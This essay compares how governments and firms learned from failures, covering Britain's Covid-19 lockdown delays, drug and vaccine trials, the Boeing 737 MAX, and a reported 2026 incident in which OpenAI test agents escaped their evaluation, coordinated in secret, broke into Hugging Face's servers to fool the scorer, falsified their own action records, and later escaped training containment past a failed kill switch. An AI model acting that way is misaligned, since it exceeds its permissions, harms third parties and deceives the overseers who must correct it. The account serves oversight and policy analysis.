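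South Korea found its first case on the same day as the United States, 20 January 2020. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it had changed its rules to allow emergency approval of private companies' tests. It approved the first such test for Covid-19 on 4 February and was testing more than 10,000 people a day by early March. This supports the pessimists' premise that institutions learn mainly after disasters, though South Korea learned from an outbreak that killed only 38 people.

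### What a week's delay did in Britain

Graham Medley, who advised the British government on epidemics, said it was already clear in February 2020 that the virus would overwhelm the health service, according to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. The government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, presented its *Module 2 Report* on these decisions in November 2025. She called February "a lost month" and the response "too little, too late".

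Officials had also misjudged the speed of the epidemic. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, said that cases could double every five or six days, and the minutes of the government's scientific advisers gave five to seven, according to HuffPost UK's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy*. A modeller from Imperial College London later estimated the doubling time at 3.7 to 4.2 days, in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). At that faster rate, cases would grow far more during any delay.

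| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 times | 4 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times |

The modeller's statement also describes how scientific caution added to the delay. The advisers wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups before confirming a figure. On 11 February, Imperial's group published its first estimate of how many infected people would die, and the official committee reported a consensus only later. Waiting for a second opinion is normally good practice, but here the epidemic could double more than once during the wait.

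A late lockdown makes the whole wave larger, including the part that comes after the lockdown starts. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) used confirmed cases in England to estimate growth in three periods. New cases rose by about 21% a day at first and by 6% under voluntary measures, then fell by about 4% a day under lockdown. If cases keep falling by 4% a day, the total from the start of the decline onwards is about 25 times the first day's number. A country that starts the decline with a quarter as many daily cases will therefore have a quarter as many in the rest of the wave.

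Cases growing 21% a day multiply by 3.8 in a week. Arnold and colleagues simulated an England that had introduced both sets of measures a week earlier and found 74% fewer cases by 1 June, almost exactly what that growth rate implies, and about 34,000 fewer deaths. The earlier start also cut the time in lockdown from 69 days to 35 in the simulation, because undoing one day of 21% growth takes nearly five days of 4% decline. People who opposed lockdowns because they valued liberty therefore had a good reason to want early action.

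The Inquiry's best-known number comes from a more detailed model, which represents care homes and hospitals separately. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that locking down a week earlier could have reduced deaths in England's first wave from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. Hallett reported this reduction as 48%, or approximately 23,000 deaths. Locking down a week later would have raised deaths to 132,800, an increase more than three times as large as the reduction from locking down a week earlier.

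The Inquiry first presented that figure with too little caution. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two critics of the Inquiry, objected that it had presented speculative modelling as historical fact. The Office for Statistics Regulation, a public watchdog, also found the wording of the report's summary too certain. It found that the model had moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, whereas the summary mentioned only the lockdown. At Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, moving the lockdown alone would have removed a week of 6% daily growth and lowered the peak by about a third instead of three quarters. Replying for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that the word "established" had been too definite but stood by the finding that the lockdown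 should have come a week earlier. There is good evidence that delay killed many people, but nobody can say with confidence how many.

### The second wave

In the spring of 2020, governments could partly blame their failings on a lack of information. By the autumn, British officials had far better data and more testing, and scientists had been predicting a second wave since early in the pandemic. Hallett found that many of the same failings recurred and called this "inexcusable". The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and brought in a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. In England, ministers tried weak restrictions first and began a second national lockdown on 5 November. They needed a third in January 2021, after a more transmissible variant had spread while all four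 UK governments were planning to relax the rules for Christmas.

This counts against the optimists more than the first wave does, because governments could observe the epidemic better but did not decide faster. But the failure was not uniform. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures that autumn, and its cases grew slowly enough for it to avoid a national lockdown until the winter. When the Delta variant appeared in the spring of 2021, all four governments delayed their plans to reopen to vaccinate more people first. A later commenter on Krakovna's post saw some improvement in the response to Omicron too, and took it as a sign that institutions get better with practice, at least at handling warnings like those they have met before. In Britain, getting that practice took about a year and three lockdowns. Formal learning was much slower. The UK government (2026) published its response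 to Hallett's findings on 25 March 2026, six years after the first lockdown.

### The two best-prepared countries

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth. New Zealand, which recorded only about 50 Covid-19 deaths in the first two years of the pandemic, was 35th.

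The researchers worked mainly from public documents, so a country earned points for having laboratories, plans and laws. The United States had excellent laboratories, but the score could not measure whether one of them would send out a kit that had failed its final check, or whether ministers would act on a plan when they needed it. Britain's plan was for influenza, and Hallett found that misleading assurances about the country's readiness had contributed to the slow start, so a reputation for being prepared can itself do harm.

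Laboratories and plans seem to help on average. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in 2023 that countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for age and for deaths that governments had failed to count. But preparations are a poor guide to how a particular government will behave under pressure, and the same caution applies to an AI company's published safety policies.

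### The RECOVERY trial

While ministers were hesitating over the lockdown, researchers at Oxford were setting up one of the most successful medical trials ever run. RECOVERY (Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy) enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. Doctors disagreed about which existing drugs might help people in hospital with Covid-19, so a computer randomly assigned each consenting patient to usual care, either alone or with one of several drugs. The organisers kept the paperwork short enough for overworked staff and followed patients largely through existing health records. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later.

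By mid-June more than 11,500 patients had joined the trial at over 175 hospitals. Of these, 2,104 had been assigned to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, and 4,321 to usual care alone. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given the drug died, against 41.4% of those given usual care alone. Across all patients the difference was much smaller, 22.9% against 25.7%. A single hospital could not have detected that difference, because with 100 patients in each group, chance alone would typically shift it by about six percentage points, twice the real effect.

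The researchers announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined the trial, and the health service adopted dexamethasone the same day. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites an estimate that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021.

The trial also helped to correct a mistake. In late March, on thin evidence, the FDA had authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients with Covid-19. RECOVERY found on 5 June that the drug did not reduce deaths, and the FDA withdrew the authorisation ten days later. As the optimistic reply to Krakovna had predicted, officials noticed a bad policy and fixed it, but they could notice it only because researchers had already set up a trial that tested the drug.

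### Vaccines in eleven months

A new vaccine usually takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome. Scientists had done much of the work before the pandemic, during decades of research on the underlying technology, some of it aimed at cancer. The rest of the speed came from how governments and companies organised the work.

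Vaccine companies normally finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, and they build factories last because a failed vaccine would leave them with useless equipment. In 2020 they overlapped the stages and began manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They could accept the financial risk because governments took on much of it. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid several developers in advance. Pfizer declined such funding for development, but the American government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if its vaccine was authorised. In Britain, a temporary Vaccine Taskforce ordered seven different vaccines, knowing that some would probably fail.

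If each of seven vaccines has a 30% chance of working, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 92%. The chances were not fully independent, since nearly all the vaccines targeted the same protein on the virus, but the taskforce reduced the risk of a shared failure by choosing four different types of vaccine. Some of the money bought nothing, and Britain cancelled one large order in 2021, but this loss was small compared with the cost of another lockdown.

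Regulators saved time by examining data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. The FDA had announced in June 2020 that it expected a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases, so regulators did not have to argue about what counted as success. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants. Of the 170 who had fallen ill with Covid-19 when the results were analyzed, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, which meant that the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases.

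Vaccine delivery was less consistent. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020 but reached about 3 million. Britain did better, giving about 132 million doses in 2021. Hallett cites a study estimating that the vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023 among people aged 25 or older.

The governments that moved slowly on restrictions were among the fastest in the world on drugs and vaccines. The people involved were about equally capable in both cases, but their incentives differed. A lockdown was certain to cause voters immediate hardship, while nobody would see the deaths it prevented. Ordering vaccines only required ministers to spend money, and the companies stood to profit if they succeeded. Researchers could also tell within months whether a drug or vaccine worked. AI safety has no measure as clear as whether a patient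 is alive after 28 days, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

### How far the comparison holds

Restaurants and airlines lost money from Covid-19 restrictions, but no industry sold the virus itself. AI companies, by contrast, earn their income from the product that a government might need to restrict, and they can lobby against restrictions. Many people also like using that product and would miss it. If Western governments hesitated to act against a virus that nobody wanted, they may well find it harder to restrict AI.

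Covid-19 was also visible. Every country counted its dead, and in March 2020 British ministers could watch Italian hospitals fill up a few weeks ahead of their own. Even the death counts were a late signal, because people typically died about three weeks after catching the virus, and infections that double every four days grow 38-fold in that time. A slow loss of human control over important decisions would produce no daily count. One reader of Krakovna's post thought AI would instead be easier to see than a virus, because it would already be doing a lot of the world's work before the most dangerous systems arrived. Krakovna answered that people might look at a harmless household robot and conclude that the warnings were overblown.

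Other differences support a more optimistic view of how governments would handle AI. They would have only a few frontier developers to oversee, rather than millions of people who can spread a virus, and a government that acts early enough can stop a model before its release. AI capabilities have also grown more slowly than Covid-19 infections did. In the two months that most governments took to respond to the pandemic, infections doubling every three or four days could have doubled 15 to 20 times. Even at the fastest rate METR has measured, a doubling every 89 days, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would grow by only about 60% in two months.

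Governments could probably keep up with AI, at least at today's pace, if they treated it as they treated Covid-19 in March 2020. But the optimistic reply to Krakovna expresses doubt that AI would produce a comparable crisis, and without one, governments would move at the speed of ordinary legislation.

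## Aircraft safety and the Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, governments and firms managed airline safety very well, which shows what they can do in ordinary times. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, testified to Congress that the risk of a fatal commercial accident had fallen 94% since 1997 (FAA, 2019). That is equivalent to the risk halving roughly every five and a half years. The FAA also counted one passenger death in more than 90 million flights over the previous ten years.

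The FAA was testifying because two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed abroad, killing 346 people. The FAA had approved the aircraft and let the rest of the fleet keep flying after the first crash.

### How aviation learns from failure

When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the aircraft takes part. Indonesia's safety board led the inquiry into the first MAX crash with help from the NTSB, according to a briefing by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). The NTSB does not write aviation rules, so it has no decisions of its own to defend and often criticises the FAA. Under American law, the NTSB's conclusions about causes cannot be used in lawsuits for damages. The FAA can reject the NTSB's recommendations but has to reply in writing.

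Crashes are too rare and too terrible for aviation to learn from them alone. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their mistakes, NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an honest error if the person reports it within ten days. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences.

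In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA also formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study safety data together. The team identified which kinds of accident killed the most people, such as flying an undamaged aircraft into a hillside. It then chose remedies and tracked whether airlines adopted them. Later it added recordings from routine flights, so analysts could count, for example, how many aircraft approached a runway too fast and see whether the number fell after a change. Other industries often skip this learning step of the feedback loop.

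Someone still has to act on the data. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found, in data the FAA already had, 85 occasions in little more than three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close there.

### Letting Boeing check its own aircraft

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so for more than fifty years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Regulators elsewhere do the same. Boeing paid its "authorized representatives," but they had the FAA's permission to confirm that a design met FAA rules. They were supposed to handle familiar, low-risk items while the FAA kept the new and dangerous ones.

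The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, the agency had delegated 79 of 91. About 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw some 1,500 Boeing representatives.

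That month Boeing surveyed its representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% had perceived "undue pressure", most of them more than once. Boeing's chief executive pointed out that 97% understood how to report it, but 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, so knowing the procedure was a weak safeguard.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, also found that Boeing's arrangements did not make the representatives independent enough, HSToday reported, and the FAA accepted all 14 of the resulting recommendations.

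### What the FAA did not know

Boeing built the 737 MAX by putting larger engines on a design from the 1960s, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

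Boeing had a large financial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, and Southwest had firm orders for 200. In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan.

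The committee found several other facts that Boeing's staff knew and the responsible FAA officials apparently did not:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the test.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to push the nose down at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed had not heard about the redesign.
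- In June 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after MCAS had fought a pilot on a test flight. Colleagues discounted them.
- By August 2017 Boeing knew that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAXs. It planned to fix this in 2020 and kept delivering the aircraft.

The rules did not require Boeing to hand over the simulator result. Some information that did reach the FAA was not shared within the agency. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about changes to the flight-control system, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not.

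### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX triggered MCAS during a flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the system. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that the crew had used the switches.

The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. As in the TWA case, one crew had survived the fault and the next did not learn how, but this time the interval between the two flights was much shorter.

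On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. A false sensor reading had again triggered MCAS.

### The risk analysis of December 2018

After the first crash, the FAA had good reason to suspect there would be another. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency order reminding pilots of the existing procedure for a tail surface that moves on its own, but the order did not mention MCAS. On 3 December, according to FlightGlobal, the agency completed a formal risk analysis, using a method that the National Academies describe as a way to quantify the risk from a safety problem in a fleet.

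FAA staff estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, more than 15 MAXs would crash over the fleet's lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of 30 years, so the estimate amounted to about one crash every two years. A review board saw the analysis on 11 December. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019.

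This looks indefensible now, but the same numbers help explain why officials accepted it. If the risk is spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, about 400 aircraft flying for seven months have only a 2% chance of a crash. That is still an expected loss of about five lives, but it probably sounded much less urgent than 15 crashes.

The weak point was an assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The estimate rises in proportion to that figure:

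| Share of crews that fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 150 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 750 | 1.2 |

By December investigators knew of two crews that had faced the fault on scheduled flights, one of which had crashed. If the 1% figure were right, the chance of losing an aircraft in the first two encounters would have been only about 2%. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, however, and other crews might have recovered without reporting the fault. Boeing's simulator test was further evidence against the assumption, but the committee found no sign that the FAA had received the results. Secrecy during certification therefore also weakened the later decision about whether to ground the fleet.

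When Boeing's engineers designed MCAS, they treated the pilot as the backup if it failed. The FAA made the same assumption when it certified the aircraft, as did the risk analysts when they estimated the danger. Because these seemingly separate checks shared an assumption, they failed together.

The FAA said that "an unsafe condition existed" from the beginning and that the analysis had helped it choose a response, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*. The FAA added that such studies often overstate the danger. Regulators have to tolerate some risk because flying is never perfectly safe. But the FAA did not publish the estimate, so airlines and passengers could not judge it for themselves. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the crashes.

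It is still unclear who was responsible. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis, and the agency would not say which senior officials had known about it. The Columbian reported that when an expert panel reviewed the method in 2022, the FAA declined to discuss this use of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to record a named owner for every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. Such a record would have shown who accepted the risk of waiting until July.

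After the second crash, China, Britain, France and many other countries grounded the MAX. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the plane. The next day, Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. It also showed him a part from the wreckage that was consistent with MCAS having been active. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon, 135 days after the first crash.

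### The reforms and the door plug

The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training for pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, required the FAA to approve individual representatives, banned interference with their work, and protected whistleblowers at manufacturers.

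The law also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not approve new aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system. The last two versions of the MAX were going to miss it. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for them but required other safety improvements, including a better way of checking the sensors whose faulty readings had triggered MCAS. The compromise was reasonable, but it also showed how hard it is to hold a large manufacturer to a deadline.

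On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair, put it back without its four bolts, and did not record the job. It also faulted the FAA for missing repeated problems of this kind. Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, had warned Boeing in 2018 that pressure to meet the schedule was endangering quality. The committee had found no evidence that this contributed to the two crashes, but his warning about the factory was still serious.

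This time the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. Within three weeks it also barred Boeing from raising MAX production above 38 a month, which gave the company a financial reason to improve its quality control. The reforms had not stopped a badly built aircraft from leaving the factory, but the regulator took a day to respond instead of months.

The FAA has since given Boeing back some of its freedom. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, it restored the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAXs and 787s (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). On 20 October it approved the largest version, the MAX 10 (OPB, 2026, *FAA clears the way for airlines*), and Boeing (2026) lists an enhanced sensor system among that model's safety features. Boeing aims to build 52 MAXs a month in 2027, its rate at the time of the second crash (CAPA,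 *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). In November, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that aircraft from a new assembly line still had to wait for an FAA audit. Returning powers gradually gives Boeing a reason to improve, but it also restores part of the arrangement that failed.

### What AI oversight could take from aviation

Aviation is good evidence that regulators can control an industry that knows more than they do. Boeing always knew more about its aircraft than the FAA did and always had competitors, yet flying became much safer.

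But the conditions were unusually favourable. American airlines make more than 10 million flights a year, so analysts can detect small changes in risk. Nobody will release frontier models in such numbers, and even 20 releases without a disaster would be statistically compatible with a risk of up to 14% per release. Most crashes also involve a fault in one aircraft or a mistake by one crew, so other aircraft can keep flying while investigators work. But every MAX had the same flawed software, just as every copy of an AI model shares that model's flaws.

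AI produces many small failures, and something like NASA's reporting system could collect them. But an AI company may be the only one to know about an incident, whereas nobody can hide an airliner crash. This is one reason for proposals to have independent bodies investigate AI incidents. Lessons also go out of date faster in AI. The 737 was still in production fifty years after its first approval, so a lesson from one crash could protect passengers for decades. AI companies replace their models within months, so lessons about how to test models and whom to tell about the results are likely to last longer than lessons about any particular model.

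Frontier developers already do much of their own safety testing, as Boeing did. Who should pay the inspectors is a separate question, but the MAX case suggests that self-testing is tolerable only if staff must report bad results and can do so without risking their careers.

No regulator has a power over AI comparable to the power to ground a fleet, either. The FAA could take every American MAX out of service in an afternoon. Foreign regulators could ban the aircraft without waiting for the FAA, and their bans partly made up for its hesitation in March 2019. But the FAA had this power for 135 days after the first crash before it used it. An AI regulator with the same power could also wait too long, unless it had the developer's worst test results and an official who had to answer for letting a model keep running.

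## How OpenAI missed and then handled its agents' break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI owned the models and ran the test, so it could have ended the test at any time that summer without a regulator's permission. The incident therefore shows how well the feedback loop works when one firm controls all five steps.

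The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability and intended each agent to work alone. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck left messages for one another, pooled what they found and looked for ways to cheat. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. This did not improve their scores. Most agents already had the right answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject them.

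### Eight weeks of warnings

The dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The last column shows the time between each warning and 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the tests.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did | Delay before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board or its significance | 54 days |
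| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual traffic, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | 22 days |
| 5 July | Someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal software service | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | 14 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | 3 days |
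| 19 July | A security tool flagged odd use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests | 5½ hours |

OpenAI's monitoring was patchy but good enough to have prevented the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports, citing an OpenAI employee, that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. Hugging Face's chief executive likened the lapse to missing "agent monitoring 101", according to Fortune (2026). Even so, people or tools noticed something wrong three times before the agents reached Hugging Face.

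The loop failed at the judging step. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were using the software service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. Similarly, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about changes to the 737 MAX that its certification engineers did not. People at OpenAI may also have taken the warnings less seriously because they were used to such incidents. The employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside OpenAI "for a while" and that the company always tried to patch them.

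On 5 July OpenAI treated the problem as a fault in a piece of software, which it repaired. The repair incidentally wiped the message board, but the models' behaviour had caused the problem. OpenAI restarted the test with the same models, and they were back on the internet within a day.

Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. OpenAI did not yet know that it was involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public the next day.

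That was quick, and no law required it. Booth reports that California's and New York's AI incident laws apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. European reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the break-in either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

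On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything involving that family of models, but they later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Even a developer that has the authority to stop a model, and wants to, may need ten days to find every copy.

### How fast a company would have to react

After the agents regained internet access on 8 July, they took about 76 hours to get into Hugging Face's systems. Once they could run their own commands there, they gained high-level control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A company that took a day to decide could have prevented the break-in but not contained it once it had begun.

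As written, OpenAI's new procedure is much faster. Automated monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it.

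OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly a fifth of what the monitored models use to run. A company in a close race would be tempted to use that computing power for something else.

OpenAI also calculates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour by studying this incident, and the next one may look different. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. They had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test run.

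### The outside investigation

OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had first written, in July, that the models broke in to obtain test solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. These falsifications were small experiments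 aimed at the scoring program, but they are a bad sign for any future inquiry that has to rely on such records.

METR had just proposed a standard for investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access investigators would need and the questions they should answer. OpenAI granted some of that access.

| What METR's proposal calls for | What OpenAI allowed |
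|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Tracing the behaviour to its origin in training | Out of scope |
| Judging whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except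 the general terms of the investigation.

Critics said that no other industry would call the investigation independent. The investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access, about $400,000 of free computing and any invitation to investigate the next incident. They took no payment, but acknowledged that a fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

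The critics are right to object to the word "independent", since Boeing does not choose which week of a flight programme the NTSB may examine. But the practical alternative in August 2026 was no outside investigation, and this one improved after the investigators pointed out gaps in their data. OpenAI invited them back and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. METR also stated that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

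The result is good evidence about the agents but almost none about the company. The scope excluded why staff let the test continue on 27 June and whether the new safeguards were adequate, so the public has only OpenAI's word on those questions. METR wants developers to log such incidents routinely and to let outsiders lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases across four companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but narrower early ones could establish the basic facts sooner. With standing access, evaluators would at least not have to negotiate terms after each incident.

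### Two pauses in training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. TechSpot noted that the company did not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace.

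About a month later, on 20 September, another internal model escaped from a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July were insufficient.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that during the summer some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case they had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Within hours the company paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest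 models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

Three days later, OpenAI also delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

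OpenAI had become quicker to act. It took about 54 days to respond properly to the May sighting, but paused training five days after the September escape. It also gave up something valuable each time, which companies under competitive pressure have rarely done. But the learning step requires checking that the remedy worked, and the September escape showed that the first remedy had not been enough.

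OpenAI also decided alone when to pause and when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Steven Adler, a former employee, told Fortune that the industry's first round of pauses was a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices should not rest on a company's voluntary process alone.

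### A dangerous model or a careless company

In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* treats the break-in as one of the clearest warnings yet of a particular way people could lose control of AI, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. Greater capability can help such agents find loopholes and hide their actions, so the Panel cautioned that stopping these agents did not prove that people could stop stronger ones.

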